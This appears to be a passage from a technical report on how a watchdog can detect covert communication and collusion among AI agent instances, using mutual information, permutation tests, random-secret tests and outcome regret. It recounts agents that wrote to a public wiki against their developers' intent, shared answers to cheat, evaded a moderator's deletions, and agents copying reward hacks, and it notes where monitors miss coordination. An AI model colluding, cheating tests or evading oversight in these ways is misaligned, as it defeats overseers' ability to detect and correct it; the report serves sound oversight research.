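| Sentinel | Codes it might share | Innocent reason for a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy of the recipient | Codes from training, or obvious enough for any copy to guess | It lacks the recipient's background |
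| Earlier version of the model | Codes that existed before the latest training | The latest training improved the model or changed its style |
| Different model of similar ability | Codes common to many models | Models use their own family's text more easily |

Comparing the recipient with each of these sentinels can narrow down the explanation. If the recipient outperforms a fresh copy that has the same task information but has not seen the earlier messages, shared training cannot explain the difference. The recipient must have picked up something during the exchange, such as a code or an innocent shorthand. If the fresh copy does as well as the recipient and a different model does worse, the copies share something the outsider lacks, which could be a code from their training or just a familiar way of writing.

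To tell a familiar style from a code, the watchdog could measure the same gap on messages that the suspected sender wrote when it had nothing to hide. The gap should be just as large there if it comes from a familiar style, but smaller if it comes from a code. But the watchdog then needs messages from the suspected model that it knows to be innocent, and this test was meant to avoid that need.

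## Correlated behaviour and the shuffling test

A watchdog that cannot test how readers respond to a message may still have logs of what each instance wrote, which tools it used and when. It can search these logs for links between what one instance does and what another does next. Such a link would show that the instances' behaviour is correlated, but not that they communicated.

### Measuring dependence from logs

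In the purchasing department from the earlier examples, suppose the summaries sometimes say "large order" and sometimes "big order". The watchdog wonders whether the word tells the second instance which supplier to choose. This invented log covers eight purchases:

| Purchase | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word in the summary | large | big | large | big | large | big | big | large |
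| Supplier chosen | North | South | North | South | South | South | North | North |

The instance chose North in three of the four purchases with "large" and in one of the four with "big". Mutual information expresses the strength of this link in bits. It compares how often each combination of word and supplier occurs, p(x, y), with how often it would occur if the two were independent, p(x)p(y):

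I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))]

Each word and each supplier appears in half of the logged purchases, so if word and supplier were independent, each combination would appear in a quarter of them. Instead, two combinations each appear in 3/8 of the purchases and the other two each appear in 1/8. The mutual information is 2 × 3/8 × log₂ 1.5 + 2 × 1/8 × log₂ 0.5, or about 0.19 bits, compared with one bit for a perfect match.

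The watchdog doesn't have to guess what each word means, because the mutual information would be the same if "large" went with South. The formula also works with more than two words or suppliers. But in a short log, the mutual information is rarely exactly zero, even for unrelated things. If someone shuffled the eight supplier entries at random, it would still average 0.11 bits.

The same calculation works for the delay before a reply, sorted into short and long, or for the tool an instance uses next. With timing, the watchdog can also count near-coincidences. Suppose the summarising instance and the purchasing instance each open the same database 20 times in a ten-hour day, at random moments. On average, fewer than one of the purchasing instance's visits per day should fall within a minute after a visit by the summarising instance. Six such visits in a day would happen by chance only about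 once in 28,000 days. But near-coincidences could also arise because both instances start jobs on the hour. To allow for this, the watchdog can slide one log forward by whole hours and count again, which keeps each instance's rhythm within the hour but removes any response to the other.

The watchdog can't detect the code by comparing the word with the choice if a secret key changes what the word means, so that "large" means North in one purchase and South in the next. But the choice still depends on what the sender knew. If the summarising instance has read a confidential file that favours one supplier, the watchdog can compare the file with the choices without using the message. This could reveal coordination even if the code is perfectly secure.

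### A permutation test by hand

A permutation test shows how easily chance could produce a link like the one in the log. The watchdog repeatedly shuffles one row of the table, which breaks any real link, and counts how often the shuffled log looks at least as suspicious as the real one.

1. It chooses a statistic in advance. Here it counts the purchases in which "large" goes with North, and the answer is three.
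2. It keeps the words in place and rearranges the suppliers. There are 70 ways to place four Norths among eight purchases.
3. It calculates the statistic for each arrangement.
4. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the real one, with a count of three or more.

| Purchases with "large" and North | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of arrangements | 1 | 16 | 36 | 16 | 1 |

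The 16 in the table is 4 × 4, because there are four ways to choose the "large" purchase that does not get North and four ways to choose the "big" one that does. The p-value is therefore 17/70, or 24%, so luck could easily explain the log. Even a perfect match would give a p-value of 1/70, or 1.4%. If 80 purchases showed the same proportions, the mutual information would still be 0.19 bits, but the p-value would be about seven in a million.

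The watchdog must also decide beforehand which direction counts as suspicious. If it would be equally concerned to see "large" go with South, it needs a two-sided test, which also counts the 17 arrangements at the other end of the table and doubles the p-value to 49%.

Eighty purchases have about 10²³ possible arrangements, so a computer tries a random sample of them. If b out of K shuffles are at least as extreme as the real log, the usual estimate is p = (b + 1)/(K + 1). The 1 added to the top and bottom counts the real arrangement, which is also one of the possible arrangements. The p-value is therefore never zero, and with 2,000 shuffles its minimum is 1/2001, or about 0.0005.

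The test assumes that without a link, every shuffled order would be as likely as the real one, which is often untrue of real logs. For example, North may have been cheaper all spring, when the summarising instance also happened to choose "large" more often. The two rows would then match without any signal. Shuffling only within each month would remove this particular problem.

### A wiki that became a message board

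In May and June 2026, AI agents from OpenAI turned a nearly abandoned German wiki into a message board. Anyone can read their posts, so the incident is a good check on whether a statistical test detects known coordination. Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues describe the incident in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published in September with almost all of the surviving posts.

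The agents had a timed task, usually made up of five related questions, that involved looking up figures on public websites. In one example, an agent had nearly 16 minutes for the first question and then a break of more than 43 minutes, during which it did not know what would come next. From the second question on, the time limits were very tight, so it helped to hear from an agent that was further ahead in the same task.

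OpenAI had meant the agents to read the internet but not to write to it. The agents found a way to edit DSEwiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Their first successful edits, on 24 May, were lists of useful links. According to the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), a volunteer moderator noticed on 2 June and began to clean up. On 16 June the agents began to message each other explicitly, and they made about 13,000 edits over the next week. When one agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it made a backup page with a name starting with ZZZ. The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few in early July.

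The investigators count about 18,000 posts. collusion.wiki uses "collude" to mean that the agents cooperated to gain an advantage in a way their developers did not intend. The posts show that the agents shared answers and ways around their restrictions and used them to cheat. The investigators did not have the agents' private reasoning, which would have revealed more about their motives. The investigators believe that a different group of agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

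### A significant result built into the data

Murtuza (2026) tried to measure the coordination with a permutation test in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*. The test counts pairs of edits that two different agents made to the same page within a set time of each other, 24 hours in the published version. It then shuffles the agents' names among the edits and counts again. If agents gathered on the same pages to work together, the real count should be higher than the shuffled counts.

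The first attempt appeared to prove this. It found 2,286,667 pairs by different agents and gave a p-value of 0.0004998. Murtuza became suspicious because the total number of pairs was also 2,286,667. The program had removed every pair by a single agent before the test. This mistake is easy to make if the same code also draws a network of links between different agents.

Four edits are enough to show the effect. Suppose agent A makes the first two edits to a page and agent B makes the next two. Of the three neighbouring pairs, only the middle one is mixed, meaning that it involves both agents. The names can be arranged in six ways:

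| Order of names | Mixed pairs, out of three | Is the middle pair mixed? |
|---|---|---|
| A A B B (the real order) | 1 | Yes |
| A B A B | 3 | Yes |
| A B B A | 2 | No |
| B A A B | 2 | No |
| B A B A | 3 | Yes |
| B B A A | 1 | Yes |

A fair test finds one mixed pair in the real order, compared with an average of two across all six orders. This correctly suggests that each agent worked in a burst. If the program first removes the pairs made by a single agent, only the middle pair is left. That pair is mixed in the real order, giving a count of one against an average of two thirds, so the same four edits now seem to show that the agents sought each other out.

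Shuffling often reaches the maximum too when there is only one pair, but with more than two million pairs it practically never does, because a shuffle falls short if even one pair lands on a single agent. So b is zero and the p-value is 1/2001, which is the 0.0004998 that Murtuza first obtained and the smallest value that 2,000 shuffles can give. The same mistake with 20,000 shuffles would have given about 0.00005, even if the agents had paid no attention to each other.

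### What the corrected test found

In the corrected test, the program listed the pairs before reading the names. Murtuza included only agents with at least five edits and left out a few general pages, such as the front page. This gave 27,162 pairs, of which 24,052 (88.6%) were mixed. This was fewer than in the shuffled logs, which suggests that single agents were editing in bursts.

The p-value was 0.0009995, or 2/2001. If a two-sided test doubles the value for one direction, this is again the lowest possible result with 2,000 shuffles, so it is little guide to the size of the effect. The share of mixed pairs, which is more informative, fell from 94% when all agents were included to 79% when the analysis was limited to those with at least ten edits. Murtuza concludes that busy agents kept returning to their own pages, mainly to build long lists of links.

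The agents' posts show that they did coordinate, though. Murtuza found language about passing on answers in 4,320 edits, about 32% of the total. One post reads "R3 confirmed, urgent status request for next cohort", where R3 is the third question. The data also show that 62 edits, made under 53 different names, reversed specific deletions by the moderator.

Even the count of 4,320 was possible only after someone had read some of the posts. An earlier search for ordinary words such as "message" and "reply" had found only 33 edits. A watchdog that could not read the posts would have had only the permutation test, which gave no sign that the agents were helping each other.

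### Why the test missed the coordination

The shuffling test counts agents who write on the same page, so it misses an agent that reads an answer there and submits it without editing the page. When an agent posts three updates in a row for others to read, the test counts the resulting pairs of edits as evidence against coordination. Some of the bursts may therefore have been messages.

The test also had very little room to find an excess of mixed pairs, because the corrected version included 606 agents. If they had all been equally active, two edits chosen at random would have come from different agents 99.8% of the time. Even if no agent had ever edited the same page twice in a day, the real share of mixed pairs could have exceeded the shuffled share by only 0.2 percentage points. Murtuza acknowledges that the test had limited power with so many agents.

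The shuffling method made bursts almost certain to stand out. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) found from the same data that most names were in use for only about two hours. Shuffling a name across the whole incident scatters its edits over several weeks, so the name rarely lands twice on one page within a day. Any agent that made two real edits to a page would then look unusually persistent. A fairer test would shuffle names only among edits made at about the same time. Murtuza suggests a different improvement, a method from social network research that preserves more of the connections between pairs.

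The front page could have distorted the result in the other direction. The number of possible pairs on a page grows roughly with the square of its edits. The front page had 2,327 edits by 342 agents, enough for 2.7 million pairs if they had all been close together in time. When Murtuza added eight general pages, including the front page, to the corrected test, the number of pairs rose from 27,162 to 556,513 and the mixed share from 88.6% to 95.2%. About 95% of all pairs then came from those eight pages, which many visitors edited regardless of what the others were doing.

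Removing such pages from the whole analysis would also be a mistake. The agents vandalised the front page and the moderator restored it at least nine times, but the page also held many of the agents' most revealing messages. Murtuza therefore left it out of the pair count and kept it in the message count.

Even an excess of mixed pairs would have been hard to interpret. De Marzo and colleagues found that agents largely chose pages from the wiki's list of recent edits. A page that took up a fifth of the last 100 entries attracted about a fifth of the agents choosing from that list. Agents who pick from the same list will often edit the same page at the same time, even if they aren't trying to help each other.

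Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. Murtuza found that pages received on average 0.6 fewer edits in the week after the moderator deleted them than in the week before (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁷), and concluded that deletion usually discouraged further editing. But De Marzo and colleagues found that a typical page received all its edits within about an hour. Editing would have stopped on most pages anyway, so the moderator's effect could be much smaller than the drop suggests. A comparison with pages of the same age that the moderator had not yet deleted would be more convincing.

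A test based on the agents' answers would have had a better chance of finding the coordination. *More than Independent* demonstrates such a test in a simulated version of the wiki. Each copy of a model takes a four-question quiz with notes that contain only two of the answers. The answers are random numbers between 4 and 12, so a copy cannot know them from training. A random guess is close enough to count as correct only about one time in 40. If copies often give correct answers that are missing from their notes, the information must have reached them some other way.

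In these experiments, copies took the missing answer from another copy's page in 17% of cases with two copies and 56% with 128, averaged over five models. The experimenters could confirm this because they had the wiki pages. A watchdog that couldn't read the pages could still compare the share of correct answers with the one in 40 expected from guessing. Counting shared pages would be less reliable, because copies of one model often choose the same page title without communicating.

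### Names are an unsure guide to instances

Comparing agents requires knowing which edits came from which agent. The wiki recorded only the names that agents gave themselves, and there were more than 3,700 of these, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*. Network addresses did little to tell agents apart, since about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

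De Marzo and colleagues point out that an agent could change its name and that several agents sometimes used the same generic name. If an agent changes its name halfway through a burst of edits, the test counts it as two agents working side by side. If two agents share a name, the test counts an exchange between them as one agent's burst. Nobody knows how often either happened, so it is unclear which way these errors biased Murtuza's result.

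Similar names do not show that agents belonged together either, because new agents tended to build their names from parts they had just seen. Of the 1,201 names that De Marzo and colleagues studied most closely, 432 contained "Open" and 409 contained "AI". Only 6% of the name parts were new when they appeared.

The agents were also doing different things. On 18 June, 753 new names belonged to a group that saved links to a government data set and took no part in the timed questions. De Marzo and colleagues restricted their main analysis to names that had written on at least one page about those questions, which left 5,929 of 13,661 edits. Murtuza's test had no such restriction, so the bursts it found may reflect agents collecting links more than agents exchanging answers.

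A watchdog inside a company should have better information, because the software that starts each instance can assign that instance a fixed identifier. If the watchdog has to rely on names the instances choose, it should run its tests once with doubtful names merged and once with them separated, to see whether the result changes.

### Comparing what agents saw with what they wrote

De Marzo and colleagues found clearer evidence of influence by taking the order of events into account. For each edit, they reconstructed what the agent could already have seen on the page and in the list of recent edits. They looked at 17 choices between two forms with the same purpose, such as writing "R4" or "#4" for the fourth question. A newcomer's likelihood of using a form rose almost in proportion to that form's share on the page.

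In 348 cases, the page and the latest uses elsewhere on the wiki favoured different forms. The newcomer followed the page in 72% of them. A watchdog could make the same comparison with symbols it doesn't understand, because it only needs to recognise that a symbol has appeared before.

This is better evidence that information passed between agents than their editing of the same page. It is still indirect, because nobody recorded what the agents read. Agents on the same page also tended to have the same task, and the task's wording could explain part of the agreement. The influence may also have been harmless, since people often adopt their colleagues' abbreviations. In a simulation, De Marzo and colleagues reproduced much of the pattern with agents that had no goals and only copied what they saw.

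### A detector that combines five kinds of trace

Two instances that hide their signal from one of these statistics may still be detected by another. Ghanem therefore proposes a detector that combines five kinds of trace. It is meant for platforms where agents from different companies interact, such as a marketplace where suppliers' agents bid for contracts. The monitor has access only to the agents' messages, tool calls and timing, perhaps for only some of the agents, and cannot inspect their models or private instructions.

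| Trace | What the detector measures | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs and outcomes | Mutual information between what an agent writes and, for example, who wins, across repeated runs | Signals in the choice of content |
| Agents' identities | How much the real result differs from results with the identities shuffled | Agents with fixed roles, such as taking turns to win |
| Wording | Distance from a model of innocent text | Signals in word choice |
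| Timing | How varied and how regular the gaps between messages are | Signals in delays |
| Tool use | How varied the sequences of tool calls and their settings are | Signals sent through tools |

Ghanem reports z = (g − μ)/σ, where g is the statistic for the real identities, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over the shuffled identities. Unlike the p-values in Murtuza's tests, z has no limit set by the number of shuffles, so it can distinguish a slight excess from a very large one.

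A classifier combines the five measurements into one score, and the detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold set on innocent control cases. Colluders would have to hide every kind of trace at once, which should leave them less room to communicate. The ceiling on detection still applies to all five traces together. Ghanem plans to test the detector against agents that keep changing their code to avoid detection, which would be a harder test than agents with a fixed code. The detector is still only a design, with no measured results.

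Some of its assumptions look doubtful. Ghanem expects the mutual information between an agent's output and the outcome to be about zero when nobody colludes, but in an honest auction it will be well above zero because the winner depends on the bids. Shuffling identities also treats the agents as interchangeable, but a company with lower costs will win more often than its rivals.

The control cases could correct for this, since Ghanem compares each score with the scores of innocent runs rather than with zero. But the controls would need a similar mix of companies, costs and models. Otherwise, combining several traces may make a false alarm look more convincing. For example, a supplier whose agent runs on a different model from the others could stand out in its wording, timing and tool use without colluding.

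## Telling communication apart from shared habits

Two instances of one model have the same weights and training, and they often start from the same prompt. A watchdog therefore can't tell from a log of their matching choices, however long, whether they communicated or would have acted alike anyway.

### Common causes

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach set out the general problem in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, after his death. Suppose that events A and B happen together more often than chance would allow, so that P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B), and that neither causes the other. According to his principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) states it, A and B then have a common cause C that makes them conditionally independent:

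P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

The correlation disappears once we hold the common cause, C, fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two geysers a mile apart that usually erupt at almost the same time. We would suspect that they share an underground source.

For AI instances, the common cause is often the prompt. Suppose two instances in separate sandboxes each choose between the suppliers North and South for the same 200 purchases. For half of the purchases, the operator gives both a prompt that stresses reliability, which leads each of them to choose North 90% of the time. For the other half, both get a prompt that stresses price, which leads each to choose South 90% of the time. On average, the choices come out like this:

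| First instance / second instance | Reliability prompt | Price prompt | All purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| North / North | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| North / South | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| South / North | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| South / South | 1 | 81 | 82 |

The two instances agree on 164 of 200 purchases. Each chooses North half the time, so they would agree on about 100 if their choices were unrelated. The mutual information between their choices is 0.32 bits per purchase overall, but zero within either prompt. Under the reliability prompt, for example, the second instance chooses North in 81 of the 90 purchases where the first does, and in nine of the ten where the first does not. Both shares are 90%, so once we know the prompt, the first instance's choice doesn't help us predict the second's.

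The instances still agree on 82% of the purchases under each prompt. Two independent coins that each land heads 90% of the time would match just as often, so agreement alone is not evidence of contact. The watchdog needs to find dependence, meaning that one instance's choice changes the probabilities of the other's.

A statistical analysis can remove the effect of a known common cause by comparing only cases in which that cause was the same. It can't do this for a cause that nobody recorded, such as a news item that both instances read. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, by Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), makes the same point about mutual information between agents, which can come from direct contact, common input or shared labels. They consider experimental controls essential for telling these apart.

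### How alike models are

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 models to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. Each answer came from a fresh session, and there was no reward for matching. Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time, two different models 36%, and two people 14%.

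Instances can produce the same random-looking string without communicating. In *Vibe Password Generation*, researchers at the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations and got the same 16-character password 18 times. Two of these conversations picked at random had the same password about one time in eight. The chance of a match between truly random passwords of that length is negligible, so a watchdog that found this string in the work of two instances, and didn't know how often the model produces it, might reasonably conclude that one had told the other.

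Models also make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, gave four small open models questions with one right and one wrong answer. Between separate runs of the same model, the errors had a correlation of 0.68, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. Between different models, the correlation was 0.40. They estimate how many independent forecasters N copies are worth as

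N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.68 are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Training to produce the answers that raters prefer makes this worse. In one model with eight billion parameters, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

Larger models from different companies can be just as alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions, though the models may have seen some of the answers in training. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models failed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. This similarity may grow as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors.

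These correlations change what a watchdog should expect from two honest reviewers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the joint rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two reviewing instances each miss 20% of the faults in some code. If their errors were independent, they would both miss the same 4% of the faults. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family, using simple classifiers that read each model's judgement from its internal activity. If the reviewers' errors were correlated that strongly, they would both miss the same 10% or slightly less. A watchdog that assumed independence would see more than twice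 as many shared failures as it expected, even though the reviewers had not communicated.

### Four comparisons

To measure how much agreement shared habits produce, the watchdog can give copies of the suspects the same prompts and tasks in separate sandboxes, with no common files or other channel between them. If the suspects agree on 80% of their choices and the isolated copies on 78%, the 80% is little evidence of communication. This comparison depends on the sandboxes really being separate. OpenAI's July agents could all write to one package repository, although OpenAI believed they were isolated. The suspects could also agree more often because they all saw something the isolated copies did not, such as a supplier's announcement that morning.

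Giving other models the suspects' full inputs can help show whether those inputs explain the suspects' choice. If unrelated models that read the announcement also choose North, the announcement probably explains the choice. If they choose differently, the suspects may still have matched without communicating, because they share habits that other models lack. Ballestero and colleagues found a 22-point gap between copies of the same model and different models, even without communication.

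Reshuffling the pairs keeps the model and the task constant. The watchdog compares each instance with its real partner, then with instances that did the partner's job on the same task in other teams. This is the permutation test from the previous section, applied to partners. If real partners agree more than reshuffled ones, the cause must be specific to the pair.

The shuffling has to stay within one task. If a watchdog shuffled partners across unrelated tasks, almost any two teammates would look coordinated, because texts written for the same task tend to be similar anyway. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, using the similarity between answers to different requests as its baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) put that baseline at about 0.11, on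 a scale where identical texts score 1. It found that two answers to the same request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs passed the original paper's convergence threshold of 0.8. Some of the effect survived, because the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* passed that threshold two to three times as often.

Even a well-made shuffle cannot rule out causes of agreement that only real partners share, such as an outdated file in their common folder. To deal with these, the watchdog can toss a coin for each task, as in the paraphrasing experiment, and withhold the messages if it lands heads. On average, the shared causes are then the same in tasks with and without messages, including causes that nobody recorded. If agreement falls when the watchdog withholds messages, the messages were producing some of it.

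That result shows influence, but the influence may be legitimate, since instances that can discuss a task should agree more than instances that can't. The watchdog still has to separate what the messages were allowed to convey from what they weren't.

### The random-secret test

The strongest test is to give one instance a random secret that the other has no permitted way to learn, then check whether the other's actions depend on it. In the purchasing department, the watchdog tosses a coin before each purchase to choose North or South, and writes in the summarising instance's confidential file that the chosen supplier would accept a lower price. The second instance, which picks the supplier, never sees the file, and the summary must not reveal its contents. The watchdog counts how often the second instance picks the supplier the coin chose.

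Shared training cannot produce a connection between the coin and the choice. Let S be the supplier selected by the coin and Y the second instance's choice. T stands for everything that could influence both instances apart from the coin, including their weights, their training, the prompt and the bids. R stands for the random numbers that the software uses to generate the second instance's reply. If nothing about the secret reaches the second instance, its choice depends only on T and R, so Y = f(T, R) for some function f. The coin is independent of T and R. Therefore

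P(Y = North | S = North) = P(f(T, R) = North) = P(Y = North | S = South)

The two instances finished training before the watchdog tossed the coin, so neither can have learned the result from training. This is true however complicated the function f is, and even if the instances think alike in every detail.

The second instance's habits don't change the expected number of matches either. If it picks North 90% of the time, it matches the coin in 90% of the purchases where the coin selected North and 10% of those where it selected South. The average is 50%, the same as for an instance that picks each supplier equally often. In the earlier example with the two prompts, the same 90% habit made two instances agree on 82% of their purchases.

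The secret must come from a proper random-number generator. If the first instance made it up, a copy might make up the same one, as Irregular's passwords show.

Suppose the second instance matches the coin in 124 of 200 purchases. If no information passes between the instances, the expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. The observed number is 24 higher than expected, or about 3.4 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce at least 124 matches in about 0.04% of such experiments. A two-sided test also counts equally large shortfalls, which could occur if a code named the supplier to avoid, and doubles the figure to about 0.09%.

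The match rate of 62% is what we would see if the second instance learned the secret in 24% of the purchases and guessed in the rest. If it chose each supplier about equally often, the mutual information is

1 + 0.62 log₂ 0.62 + 0.38 log₂ 0.38 ≈ 0.04 bits per purchase

The test is much better at detecting that information passed than at measuring how much. The 95% confidence interval for the match rate runs from about 55% to 69%, which corresponds to 0.01 to 0.10 bits of information.

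Because the test does not use the messages, it also covers signals sent through the timing of replies or through a channel nobody has thought of. The watchdog can check its own analysis by tossing a second coin for each purchase and showing the result to no one. If the choices appear to depend on that coin too, the analysis is flawed.

The simulated wiki in *More than Independent* comes close to this test, because the quiz answers in the copies' notes were random. Two copies of the model Gemma 3 27B picked the same page title about 64% of the time, and two copies of Qwen3-8B did so about 30% of the time. When a Gemma copy was paired with a Qwen copy, the rate was about 5%. Shared habits fully explain the matching titles, but not the answers that copies then took from each other's pages.

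### Noninterference

The property that the coin tests is known in computer science as noninterference. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined it in 1982 to mean that nothing one group of users does can change what another group sees. For secrets, this means that changing only the secret must not change what an outsider observes. If the program uses random numbers, the probabilities of what the outsider observes must stay the same. The equation for the purchasing instance expresses this requirement.

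Security researchers can sometimes prove noninterference by analysing a program's code. The watchdog has only a sample of the instances' behaviour, so it can find violations but cannot prove that there are none. Finding 124 matches out of 200 would be good evidence of a violation, but finding 100 would not rule out a weak or occasional flow of information.

Most useful software cannot satisfy strict noninterference. A login page that rejects a wrong password reveals a little about the right one, and a summary is useful only if it influences the purchasing instance. The watchdog must therefore pick a secret that the permitted messages don't need to reflect. It should also make the two versions of the file equally long, because a longer file could delay the summary and reveal the secret without either instance doing anything unusual.

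### What the test misses

The instances may be able to communicate but have no reason to pass on this secret. In *More than Independent*, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never passed on answers when the prompt forbade sharing. Without that rule, they obtained a missing answer from another copy in 55% of the possible cases. A test run with the rule in place would have missed that the copies could communicate. The secret should be useful to the recipient, and the test should run under the instances' normal instructions.

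Rare signalling is hard to detect too. If the second instance learned the secret in one purchase out of twenty, the match rate would be 52.5%. With 200 purchases and a false-positive rate of 1%, the watchdog would detect the signalling only about 5% of the time. It would need about 4,000 purchases to detect it 80% of the time.

Instances may also follow a plan they did not need to discuss. If training has taught both of them to favour North, they don't have to exchange any information, and the coin will show no connection. They can also arrive at the same plan separately. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that they would be rewarded only for matching another model's answer, copies of one model matched 72% of the time, up from 58%. When asked for any positive number, the models chose the number 1 in 5.8% of cases without that incentive and 78.8% with it. To detect such plans, a watchdog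 has to look for the damage itself, for example by testing bids in an auction.

An instance that recognises the test can stop signalling until it is over. An artificial note about a supplier's prices may reveal the test, especially if similar notes appear before every purchase. The watchdog can make the test harder to recognise by using confidential files that already exist and randomising which instance receives which file.

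A positive result shows that information flowed, but not that anyone intended it to. An instance that has just read that North would accept a lower price may describe North a little more warmly without meaning to pass on the secret. The second instance would then choose North more often, and the number of matches would rise just as it would with a code.

### Influence in plain sight

Agents can also change each other's behaviour just by being observed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the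 test expected. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' submissions from the previous round, each usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

The first result shows how a common cause can look like coordination. In the first round, 33% of the agents in teams cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone in an earlier experiment. The agents in teams had not seen what their teammates did, because the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that a submission would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given that sentence, while agents in teams with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 without it.

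To measure influence, Vaid controlled what the record contained. Among agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 44% cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, and 96% cheated when it contained one. Both groups had the same weights, instructions and problems, so the difference must come from what the agents saw. For two other OpenAI models, the share that cheated rose from 9% to 86% and from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 did not follow the example, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases with an accepted cheat in the record.

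Whether the record contains a cheat plays the same role here as the coin in the random-secret test. If half of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents had seen a cheat and half had not, the mutual information between the record and their behaviour would be about 0.27 bits per agent, six times as much as in the purchasing example. Yet there was no hidden code, since the teammate's program was in a file that anyone could open.

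In one experiment, a monitor that read only the agents' chat would have missed the influence on cheating. Agents cheated about as often when the cheater recommended the approach in a message (53 of 84) as when there was no message (54 of 84), though an honest agent's warning in the chat reduced the number to 18. Some agents cheated without having seen anyone else do it. When the record showed six honest teammates all failing the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

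Some of Vaid's most striking figures are weaker evidence of influence. In live teams, 94% of the agents who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, the rates were 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest. But Vaid did not assign how teammates or neighbours behaved. If some problems tempt agents more than others, teammates working on the same tempting problem would all tend to cheat, even if they ignored each other.

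The same difficulty arises with real incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents probably would not have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Agents that read it may have been more inclined to cheat than those that didn't, so comparing the two groups would exaggerate the board's influence.

If a random-secret test is positive, the watchdog should check early whether the recipient could see the sender's work in a shared file or record. A human can read that material directly, which is much easier than searching for a code.

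## Signs of collusion in outcomes

A random secret can show that information passed between two instances, but not that this harmed anyone. A watchdog can also ignore the messages and check whether the results are better for some members of the group, and worse for everyone else, than they would have been with honest work. This bears directly on misuse, the most serious of the four claims, but the watchdog has to know what honest work would have produced.

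### Regret

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind for teams of AI agents that share one goal. Each agent makes a choice, such as which task to take, and a formula adds up what all the choices are worth to the team. Regret is the best total the team could have reached minus the total it did reach. A suspected coalition inside the team may have a separate objective, such as its own members' points.

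Suppose three instances each pick one of four software tickets. The invented table below gives the points each would earn. If two instances pick the same ticket, neither earns anything.

| Instance | Login | Search | Database | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The best total is 23, with A on the database, B on search and C on login. If A and B care only about their combined score, they do better when A takes login, which raises it from 14 to 16. C is left with the database and scores 2, so the total falls to 18 and the regret is 5.

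Nakamura and colleagues allow for mixed motives by giving the coalition's objective F_c a weight λ and the team's objective F_n the rest:

F = (1 − λ)F_n + λF_c

Here, cheating gives the coalition 2 more points and the team 5 fewer, so A and B prefer it only when 2λ > 5(1 − λ), that is, when λ is above about 0.71.

A second measure, the coalition advantage, is meant to show who loses out. An agent's missed points are the points it could have gained by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The coalition advantage is the average of missed points among agents outside the coalition minus the average within it.

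| What happens | Total | Regret | Coalition advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best joint result | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| A takes login, leaving C the database | 18 | 5 | 0 |
| A and B both pick search by mistake | 9 | 14 | −4.5 |
| C picks the manual by mistake | 15 | 8 | 7 |

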